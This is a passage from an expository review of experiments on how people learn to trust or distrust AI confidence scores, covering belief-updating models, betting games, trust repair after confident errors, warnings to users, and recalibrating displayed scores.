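Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of how participants interpreted the scores and changed that interpretation from trial to trial. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the participant's perceived accuracy, meaning the chance they give the AI of being right, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

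The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every score. The slope $w$ is sensitivity to confidence, or how much a higher score raises perceived accuracy. Someone who takes scores at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$.

Before seeing any outcomes, participants had an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69. A person with those values reads a displayed 90% as 89%, 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. New users therefore took high scores almost at face value but read low ones as higher than displayed. These are averages from a fitted model, and sensitivity in particular varied widely between people.

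After each trial, the participant learns whether the AI was right ($g = 1$) or wrong ($g = 0$). The difference between that outcome and the perceived accuracy, $\delta = g - v$, is the prediction error. It changes both parameters:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule. The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set how much each surprise changes baseline trust and sensitivity, respectively, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, while the rate for sensitivity was 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one.

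If the AI shows 90% confidence, which is 2.20 in log-odds, a participant with the average starting values has a perceived accuracy of $0.60 + 0.69 \times 2.20 = 2.12$ in log-odds, or a probability of 0.89. Because the answer was wrong in this example, the prediction error is −0.89. Baseline trust falls to $0.60 - 0.46 \times 0.89 = 0.19$, and sensitivity falls to $0.69 - 0.05 \times 0.89 \times 2.20 = 0.59$. The next time the AI shows 90%, perceived accuracy is $0.19 + 0.59 \times 2.20 = 1.49$ in log-odds, or a probability of 0.82.

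One confident error thus lowers perceived accuracy by 7 points when the AI displays 90% confidence. The drop is larger at 50% confidence, from 65% to 55%, because most of the change is in baseline trust, which applies to every confidence score. The model has only these two parameters, so it can't describe a user who learns that an AI is overconfident about drug interactions but reliable on everything else.

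The next table compares the overconfident AI's true accuracy at each score with the accuracy people believed it had, according to the model. The true rates follow from the distributions the researchers used to generate the scores. The beliefs are calculated from the average values of $b$ and $w$ at the start and after 50 trials, when $b$ was −1.9 and $w$ was about 2.8.

| Score shown | Answers that were right | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy after 50 trials |
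|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost none | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 70% | 26% | 77% | 62% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | Almost all | 89% | 99% |

People learned a good deal, although they still trusted scores of 60% and 70% too much. The table also shows that the AI was overconfident overall, with an average score of about 69% and an accuracy of 50%, but its answers at 80% and 90% were right more often than the scores implied. About one in every 4,000 wrong answers would have been shown at 90%, like the one in the worked example. Participants could do very well by accepting every answer shown at 80% or more and rejecting the rest.

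Overconfident systems in actual use make plenty of errors at their highest confidence. GPT-4o's most certain English answers were wrong 11% of the time, and no confidence cut-off would have removed those errors. The experiment is good evidence that people can quickly find a cut-off when one exists, but its participants never had to learn that an AI displaying 90% confidence is right only 75% of the time.

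The model also doesn't explain why some people failed to learn. Among people with the reversed AI, those who learned had a sensitivity learning rate of 0.50 after wrong answers, compared with 0.015 among those who didn't. But the researchers estimated these rates from much the same judgements they had used to sort people into the two groups, so the rates only describe how the groups differed.

### When people fail to correct a constant bias

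People did much worse in an earlier experiment, despite seeing more outcomes. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two advisers judge which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. The advisers were fictional, but the researchers presented them as other participants. Each adviser moved a marker left or right on a scale, further out for higher confidence, and then the correct answer appeared.

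After 120 of these trials, participants placed 60 bets of their own. They couldn't see the pictures, only the two advisers' answers, which always disagreed. They had to bet on one of the answers, and they found out how many bets they had won only at the end of the experiment.

Each participant had one calibrated adviser and one miscalibrated adviser, who was 15 points overconfident for half of the participants and 15 points underconfident for the rest. The two advisers were equally accurate, so the best strategy was to correct the miscalibrated adviser's confidence by 15 points and then back the adviser with the higher confidence. If the overconfident adviser was 85% sure and the calibrated one was 75% sure, the participant should have read the 85% as 70% and backed the calibrated adviser.

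Stanciu and Fiser used the bets to estimate how much people corrected for miscalibration. With the overconfident adviser, people corrected by an average of 0.4 points in the right direction, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points in the right direction to 2.3 in the wrong one. With the underconfident adviser, they corrected by about 4 points in the wrong direction, which gave an extra advantage to the calibrated adviser, who sounded surer. In that group, 77% said they would rather work with the calibrated adviser in future, although the two advisers had been right equally often.

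A lack of evidence can't explain this. Participants saw 120 outcomes from each adviser, and by the formula above, 73 are enough to detect a 15-point gap. They also saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence every 30 trials.

In a comparison round, the people who had seen the overconfident adviser also bet on a different pair of advisers, who expressed equal confidence on average but differed in accuracy. The best correction was again 15 points, and people made one of about 13 (95% interval 10 to 17). They had not adjusted as well when the advisers were equally accurate but one was overconfident. Similarly, in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, a model's observed accuracy changed people's decisions far more than its confidence did. People may keep track of how often a source is right without comparing that rate to the source's confidence.

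The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. In the coloured-dot experiment, reading the scores correctly could raise accuracy from 50% to 97%. In the experiment with two advisers, correcting for the bias changed the best choice on only about a third of the bets, and the corrected confidence levels on those bets were always within 15 points of each other. Anyone who took the advisers' confidence at face value would have lost some bets, but not in an obvious pattern.

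The dot experiment also told participants about each mistake right after they made it. Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched other people's results and then bet without feedback, so they couldn't find out if their strategy was poor. Their scale also used only verbal labels and shades of grey, with no numbers. But neither difference can be the whole explanation, because people did well in the comparison round with the same scale and no feedback.

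The task itself probably matters more. People judging the dots only had to learn which scores went with right answers, while people choosing between the advisers had to work out how much one of them overstated their confidence, remember the amount and subtract it on every bet. Stanciu and Fiser are cautious about their result because people varied widely in how they responded to the overconfident adviser. Some may have made the correction while others simply favoured confidence. Repeating the dot experiment with realistic AUCs and a 10- or 15-point bias would show how much of the fast learning remains.

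### How far each outcome moves people's estimates

People take some time to learn even an AI's overall accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant showed no confidence scores. It was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did ten trials of each task. On each trial, they chose between the AI's answer and their own, learned whether the AI was right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

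The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule. If the learner begins with an estimate $p_0$ and treats it as worth $S$ earlier answers, then after $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones the new estimate is

$$\frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

To find $S$ for each person, they asked in advance how a single right or wrong answer would change that person's estimate.

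Suppose someone expects an assistant to be 70% accurate and gives that expectation the weight of ten answers. If the assistant then gets three of ten grammar questions right, the ideal estimate is (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. Participants updated their estimates at about half the ideal rate, so this person would still expect around 60% accuracy from an assistant that is right 30% of the time.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change at all after an outcome. When people did change their estimates, they changed them by almost as much as the ideal learner. People were more likely to change an estimate when the outcome was further from it.

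People who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials missed its actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points in their final estimates, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. Some of them may still have learned something, because people may round to convenient numbers or ignore changes that they think are too small to report.

If people revise their beliefs mostly after large surprises, moderate overconfidence will be especially hard for them to notice. An AI that shows 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time makes three errors in ten answers when its users expect two, and no single error is as surprising as one at 99% would be. This is an inference from evidence about an assistant that showed no confidence, but it agrees with the detection calculation, in which gross errors near the top of the scale could be detected soonest.

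Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their beliefs from one task to the next. People whose final estimate was 10 points higher in one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher on average, although the assistant's accuracy differed greatly between the tasks. This partly supports the assumption, in the drug-interaction example, that users carry trust over from familiar topics.

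### Learning without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people received the correct answers, they adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to match its accuracy within a few rounds. It also notes that such feedback may be rare in everyday use. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear, and many historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a definite answer.

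Without feedback, people can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) tested whether people can judge an adviser from this agreement alone. Its 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which held more and how sure they were, heard advice in a recorded voice, and gave a final answer. The difficulty was adjusted so that each person's first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

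Each participant had four advisers, shown as photographs of people. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure, while the other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung describe the advisers in each pair as differing in calibration, but in the terms used here they differ in discrimination.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who were more accurate or whose confidence was informative, and moved further toward their advice. Feedback did not reliably change either pattern. That result is encouraging but weak, because each group had only 23 people. When the researchers analysed the group without feedback separately, the differences in how far people followed the advice were statistically significant, but the differences in trust ratings were not.

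Agreement is a useful but diluted substitute for feedback. On a question with two options, if a person is right with probability $a$, an adviser is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

A person who is right 71% of the time will agree with the adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with the adviser who is right 60% of the time on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. If an AI displayed 80% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, the same person would agree with it only about 4 points less often than if it were right 80% of the time. Even someone who knew their own accuracy exactly would need about 1,100 answers to detect that difference, instead of 165.

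People can do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they are sure of the answer. If they are right on 95% of such questions, about 210 are enough to detect the same gap. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a model with this weighting predicted participants' final confidence better than one that only counted agreements. But this method teaches people about the AI on the questions where they need it least, and the AI may be calibrated differently on the questions where they need help.

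Agreement becomes misleading when the adviser makes the same mistakes as the person. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time. She agreed with 79% of their right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so her agreement was slight evidence that the participant was wrong. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on how much people trusted the advisers. Without feedback, trust ratings depended on agreement and not detectably on accuracy, although people still followed the more accurate advisers slightly more.

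In the third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Participants without feedback rated the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident as the most trustworthy, while those with feedback trusted that adviser least. That adviser was also the least useful of the three, because agreement helps less when someone is already sure.

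A chatbot could easily resemble these agreeable advisers. It learns from many of the same books and websites as its users, and may very confidently repeat a popular misconception to someone who already believes it. The user would then see no sign of an error. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell, without feedback, that a source's average confidence is too high. In the one experiment where the advisers varied their confidence, all four sounded sure exactly half the time.

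### When outcomes arrive late

Delayed feedback creates a different difficulty, because users have to work out which advice caused an outcome. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval strategy game. Once a minute, up to seven times, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send out to attack and how many to keep for defence. One AI recommended a number for attack and another a number for defence, so the final score could reflect up to 14 recommendations.

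In Parakh and Feigh's study, players often failed to identify the decisions that had led to a bad result, and tended to blame one of the two AIs. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Of the 26 players in the analysis, 13 saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. Parakh and Feigh pooled them with the other 13, so the results don't show whether the scores helped players decide which AI to blame. Still, a player who doesn't know which recommendation failed can't check whether its confidence score was justified.

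Sah and colleagues found that people may not look for the truth even when it is available immediately, particularly if their adviser sounds confident. A user who checks one in ten of the answers marked 80% confident would have to receive about 1,650 such answers to collect the 165 outcomes needed to detect a 10-point error.

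## How trust falls and recovers after confident errors

People need to see many outcomes to detect a steady 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but they easily notice a run of wrong answers shown at 90% confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how people treat an AI's confidence after such a run ends.

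### The betting game

Dhuliawala and colleagues had 297 people judge a simulated question-answering system. Most of them saw 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and its confidence. They said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they had won or lost. The questions were fictional and left out key information, so nobody could know the answers, and the confidence score was almost the only useful clue. When the researchers had tried real trivia questions, some participants looked up the answers to win more money.

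For each question, a computer first set whether the AI would be right and then drew a confidence score at random from a fixed range.

| Kind of answer | How often the AI is right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently wrong | Never | – | 70–100% |
| Unconfidently right | Always | 10–40% | – |

The control group saw 60 ordinary answers. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five that were either confidently wrong or unconfidently right, and then 45 more ordinary ones.

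Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary answers calibrated, but they were not by the definition used so far. Every ordinary answer with confidence above 55% was right, and every one below 45% was wrong. Average confidence was 57% and accuracy was 70%, and the ranges in the table imply an expected calibration error of about 27 points. But the scores separated right answers from wrong ones extremely well, with an AUC of about 0.96. A player who accepted every ordinary answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged 91% of the ordinary answers correctly. The experiment therefore tested a very informative score that briefly became misleading.

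The researchers used bets to measure trust because trust can't be observed directly and people's reports of it can differ from what they do. But players bet on their own judgement of each answer. Someone who is sure that an answer shown at 25% is wrong will also bet a lot, so a high bet shows trust in the confidence score and not necessarily in the answer. Attitudes to risk matter too. If a player's judgement has a probability $q$ of being right, a bet of $b$ cents earns on average

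$$b\,(2q - 1).$$

Anyone who cared only about average winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever $q$ was above 50%, so a bet of 5 cents reflects some dislike of losing money as well as doubt about the score.

### After five misleading answers

People who had seen five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, and 78% of their bets were correct. The control group bet 7 cents on average, and 89% of their bets were correct. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the errors, allowing for any steady trend over time, and found that the errors lowered bets by 1.4 cents.

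After the misleading answers stopped, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question. The group that had seen unconfident right answers earned 4.2 cents, and the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents. Unconfident right answers also reliably lowered bets, but less than confident errors did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust more than unconfident right answers do. They mention earlier evidence that people are more sympathetic to underconfident people, but warn against assuming that the same holds for AI. The difference could also come from the study's design. Confident errors make users doubt high scores, while unconfident right answers make them doubt low ones. About 52% of the ordinary answers had scores above 55%, but only about 21% had scores below 45%. Even if both were equally damaging, doubt about high scores would therefore affect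 more than twice as many later bets. The difference might be smaller, or even reversed, with an AI that usually displayed low confidence.

### From one error to nine

The researchers varied the number of confident errors in further groups of 27 to 39 people. The table gives average bets and correct judgements up to and after question 40, and earnings after the errors ended.

| Confident errors | Change in each person's bets | Average bet, before and after question 40 | Correct judgements, before and after question 40 | Earnings per question |
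|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢, 6.8¢ | 92%, 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢, 6.4¢ | 87%, 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢, 5.9¢ | 84%, 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢, 5.3¢ | 86%, 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢, 5.5¢ | 80%, 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢, 5.8¢ | 72%, 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error did not reliably lower bets. Bets fell most after five errors, but the groups were small, so the differences between five, seven and nine errors could be due to chance.

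The table shows a higher share of correct judgements after five errors than the 78% reported for the main comparison. The 78% may include the five misleading answers. If people judged almost none of those correctly and 87% of the next 45, they would be right on about 78% of all 50.

After question 40, people who had seen five errors were again judging answers nearly as well as the control group, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. Judgement fell much further among people who had seen nine errors, and it recovered only partly.

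If we assume that people bet equally on their right and wrong judgements, we can use the formula for average winnings to estimate roughly how much each change reduced earnings. After five errors, about three-quarters of the lost earnings came from smaller bets and the rest from poorer judgement. After nine errors, the proportions were roughly reversed, at least up to question 40. Outside the game, a user who is only less willing to bet might accept the same answers as before but spend longer checking them, while one whose judgement has suffered will reject more right answers or accept more wrong ones.

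### When caution stops paying

It was reasonable for players to bet less at first. By question 15, someone who had seen five confident errors would typically have seen about ten answers with scores above 55%, only half of them right. Over the next 45 questions, that person would see about 24 more such answers, all of them right. Average bets after five errors did not rise, even though the record for high scores would by then be about 29 right out of 34, or 85%, and better still for someone who gave more weight to recent answers.

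Once the errors had stopped, an ordinary answer that scored above 55% was always right, so players lost a cent in winnings for every cent they held back. If half of the high-scoring answers had still been wrong, players would have broken even on average by accepting them, so holding back would have cost nothing. If more than half had been wrong, smaller bets would have saved money. At question 15, players could not know which of these situations they were in.

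Staying cautious after confident errors is useful when the AI remains overconfident. In the coloured-dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, the overconfidence never went away, so people who learned to demand a higher confidence score were right to keep doing so. If the fault was temporary or a developer has fixed it, the same caution makes people reject or double-check good answers.

The loss of trust lasted through 45 questions, but the betting game took less than seven minutes on average, and the loss may not last for days. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the longer gaps between uses of an AI in everyday life might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

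### Whether distrust spreads

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads from one kind of question to another by mixing labelled trivia and maths questions. The confident errors came only in trivia for 31 people and only in maths for another 31. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. People distinguished between the two, but more than half of the drop carried over.

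Some spread of distrust between tasks is sensible, because a fault in one part of a system may be a sign of faults elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show how much was justified, since players had no information about how the AI's errors on trivia and maths were related. Biswas and colleagues found a similar partial carry-over of beliefs between tasks. They also describe work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

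### How predictable the bets were

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained several statistical models to predict what players would do, and tested them on players who were not in the training data.

| Model | Correct predictions of whether the player accepts the answer | Average error in predicting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 69.2% | 3.2¢ |
| Current confidence score only | 81.8% | 2.9¢ |
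| Score plus a summary of past behaviour | 82.8% | 2.0¢ |
| Neural network that processes the sequence of questions | 85.0% | 1.8¢ |

The current score alone predicted most decisions to accept or reject an answer, and past behaviour added little. Past behaviour helped much more in predicting the size of the bet. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that the history of the interaction is key to predicting trust. But the most useful item in that history was the player's own average bet so far, and some people bet more than others whatever the AI does. The improvement in predicting bets therefore reflects stable differences between people as well as trust gained or lost during the game.

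### Later experiments on errors

No one appears to have directly replicated the betting game. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also measured reliance with money, but its AI showed no confidence scores. In the study, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Participants therefore had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

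Average bids fell by 6 cents, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's record were a reliable guide, its expected reward would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 35 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the effort involved or doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low even after one error. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

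The timing of an error can matter as well. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 classified images each. Most saw one error, on the first, last or a randomly chosen image, and some saw none. Trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well. All the confident errors in the betting game came early, so the game does not show how people would react to the same errors after a long good record.

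People may also judge an error more harshly because it came from an AI. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that managers made larger adjustments to forecasts after an AI performed poorly than after a traditional model performed identically.

People who have lost some trust in an AI after seeing its errors can still be persuaded by it when they are unsure of their own answers. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Participants had been very sure of their answers to these questions. On a fifth question, about which they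 were unsure, the chatbot argued against whatever answer they had given, so it was right for about half of them. It persuaded 61% of them. In the experiments without feedback, trust did not fall in this way.

### Attempts to repair trust

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each person also got one of three things meant to restore trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust dropped right after the error and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable each answer was. Recovery slowed over time and did not differ between the three approaches. Since everyone got one of them, the experiment can't show whether any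 was better than doing nothing, and the groups, of about 23 people each, were small enough that modest differences could easily have gone undetected.

Apologies seem to help somewhat. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot that had failed to deliver building materials made a sad face and apologised. The apology restored 44% of the trust the robot had lost, bringing trust back to roughly its level before people had seen the robot work. In a second task, the apology restored 38%.

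*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites evidence from Han and Ko that later corrections can partly repair a sharp loss of trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises research finding that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restores trust after repeated failures, but that showing a system has improved can raise trust above its original level. An apology doesn't make the next confident answer more accurate, so if the fault remains, restoring trust leads people to accept more wrong answers.

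### Use over days and years

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance immediately after people use a system. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer. They gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on seven days over up to two weeks, and each day they rated their trust in it and compared their earnings with the estimate.

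The tool showed earnings estimates without confidence scores, and drivers could check those estimates against what they earned. Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the estimate 49% of the time, beat it 23% and fell short 28%. On days when earnings at least matched the estimate, trust was higher, and drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their use of the tool the next day, even after controlling for their reported trust.

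The difference in trust began at about half a point on a five-point scale and shrank by 0.12 points a day in the statistical model, so it would disappear in under five days. This may overstate how quickly trust recovered, because 18 of the 51 drivers left before completing all seven days. If disappointed drivers were more likely to leave, average trust among the rest would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. A laboratory experiment that keeps everyone to the end avoids this problem, but it can't show whether people would stop using the system, which is one of the main things they do when they lose trust.

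Chen and colleagues also varied how the tool presented uncertainty. Some drivers saw a single estimate of their weekly earnings, and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one. Before using the tool, drivers shown the range rated their trust in it at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.3 for those shown the single estimate. A third version added more cautious wording to the range. Drivers shown this version reported less day-to-day trust than those shown the plain range, but they were more likely to keep using the tool than those shown the single estimate. Each version had only about 13 drivers, and much of the difference in use came from who dropped out.

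First impressions may have a lasting effect. In interviews, three drivers said their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool later. Drivers whose first-day earnings at least matched the estimate also gave higher trust ratings at the end of the study, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Professionals who use a system for longer can come to trust it without believing it is always right. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over three sessions, people's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and became more accurate, but people still gave weight to their first impressions.

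*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts, some of whom had worked with an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. They had come to trust it although they could clearly describe its flaws. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because they made the system harder to understand and control. Correcting a system's confidence scores could have the same effect. Users who had learned that 90% meant 75% would keep discounting the new scores until they had seen enough outcomes to learn otherwise.

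## Warning users, recalibrating the display and exaggerating it on purpose

Users are slow to discover on their own that a confidence score is wrong. A developer who knows about the fault can warn them or correct the score before they see it. Some researchers have also exaggerated scores on purpose to make up for users' reluctance to take advice.

### Warning users that the score is wrong

Li and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment with city photographs. Another 126 people worked with the underconfident, calibrated or overconfident AI, 42 with each. Before the ten practice photographs, participants read a page describing which kind of AI they had, with an example, such as that an overconfident AI might display 90% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. After each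 practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they saw their own accuracy and the AI's. They received no feedback on the next 30 photographs, as in the first experiment.

After practice, 74% of the people with an overconfident AI said it was overconfident, compared with 26% in the first experiment. That improvement is less surprising than the other 26% still getting it wrong, since they had read the answer a few minutes earlier.

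The table compares the two experiments, using figures from the paper's April 2024 version.

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI, no warning | 41.3% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |
| Overconfident AI, warning and feedback | 31.6% | 80.4% | 46.1% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident AI, no warning | 29.6% | 83.3% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
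| Underconfident AI, warning and feedback | 32.1% | 80.3% | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated AI, no information | 28.2% | 73.0% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| Calibrated AI, told so, with feedback | 29.1% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 12.5 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced over-reliance by about 10 points but raised under-reliance by 7, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. We can estimate these effects in answers per person by assuming that the under-reliance rate counts all 21 photographs on which the AI was right, and that people who changed their answer always switched to the AI's. Without a warning, each person corrected about 5.6 wrong first answers by following right advice and lost about 3.5 right ones by following wrong advice. With the warning, those numbers fell to about 4.1 and 1.7, so people missed almost as many extra corrections as they avoided mistakes. People who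 knew that their AI was calibrated lost about as few right answers (2.0) as those who were warned, but corrected more wrong ones (5.7).

The experiment was too small to show that warnings are useless. Individual gains varied so much that the warning's true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4. A 4-point gain would recover most of the accuracy lost to overconfidence. The people with and without a warning also came from separate experiments rather than being randomly assigned within one, although the two calibrated groups performed almost identically. Everyone received the statement, the feedback and the summary together, so their separate effects are unknown.

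### Why distrust spread to the predictions

Participants separately rated their trust in the AI's confidence score and in the accuracy of its predictions. For the overconfident AI, average trust in the score was 4.9 without the warning and 4.2 with it. Trust in the predictions fell about as much, from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was right 70% of the time in every group.

Some of that fall was reasonable. A person who takes an average score of 80% at face value expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and should think less of it after learning that the true figure is 70%. But people with the underconfident AI learned that it was right more often than its scores suggested, 70% of the time rather than 60%, and their trust in its predictions still fell, from 5.0 to 4.4. People seem to have taken "miscalibrated" to mean "worse", whether the scores were too high or too low.

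Their behaviour fits this reading. Adoption rates were about 45% for both the overconfident and the underconfident AI, well below the 59% for the calibrated AI. If people had used the warning to correct the confidence score, they would have followed the overconfident AI less and the underconfident AI noticeably more. People who trusted the predictions less also tended to reject more correct advice, though the correlation was modest.

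Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The wording of the warnings may also have contributed, because the examples in both described a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, twice the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence score of 80% would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and would have had good reason to ignore the AI. But this can't explain the underconfident group's behavior, because adding 20 points to 60% would have made the AI look better than it was.

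A warning that gave the true accuracy at each confidence score might work better, since users could see how much to correct each score. Li and colleagues still favour telling users about miscalibration, but they consider calibrated scores the fundamental solution. Their second experiment supports that view, as people with the calibrated AI gained 12.5 points and people warned about the overconfident AI gained 8.0, a statistically significant difference.

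### Correcting the score before display

The simplest way to correct a system's confidence scores is to test it on questions with known answers. The developer groups the system's answers by score and replaces each score with the percentage of answers in its group that were right. The hypothetical system used earlier to illustrate calibration error would then show 55%, 70% and 80% instead of 60%, 80% and 95%.

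The main difficulty in recalibrating a display is getting enough data. That system gave 40 answers with 80% confidence, of which 28 were right. The 95% margin of error around that 70% accuracy is about 14 points in either direction, so the correction could easily introduce an error as large as the one it was meant to fix. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 answers at that confidence level, and a system with ten confidence bins would need about 3,200 answers if they were spread evenly.

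Developers can manage with fewer answers if they assume a shape for the correction. Temperature scaling, a common choice, divides the log-odds of every score by one number $T$:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{shown}}) = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}.$$

With $T = 1.64$, the invented system's 80% becomes 70%, which matches its accuracy at that score, and its 60% becomes 56%, close to the true 55%. But its 95% becomes 86%, when only 80% of those answers were right. A single value of $T$ can't correct every kind of miscalibration, and here it leaves the largest error at the scores users trust most.

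With either method, a correction learned from clear photographs may fail on blurred ones, and it can become outdated when the model or its users change.

A correction that always gives higher scores to answers that had higher scores before is called monotone. It can't improve discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores, because it leaves that order unchanged for every pair:

$$s_1 > s_2 \iff g(s_1) > g(s_2).$$

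Suppose a system shows 90% confidence on half of its answers and 60% on the other half, but is right 75% of the time in each half. Recalibrating the display correctly would make it show 75% on every answer. Users would no longer see a difference in confidence that doesn't reflect accuracy, but the display still wouldn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

When the order of the scores is informative but wrong, a developer can change it. Flipping the scale would make the scores of the reversed AI that Li and Steyvers tested excellent at separating right answers from wrong ones. This correction lowers the high scores and raises the low ones, so it is not monotone in the required direction. But no function of the score alone can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. That requires new information, for example from a better model or the user.

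### Exaggerating the score

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that if people give advice too little weight, an AI that overstates its confidence could lead to better decisions than one that shows a calibrated score.

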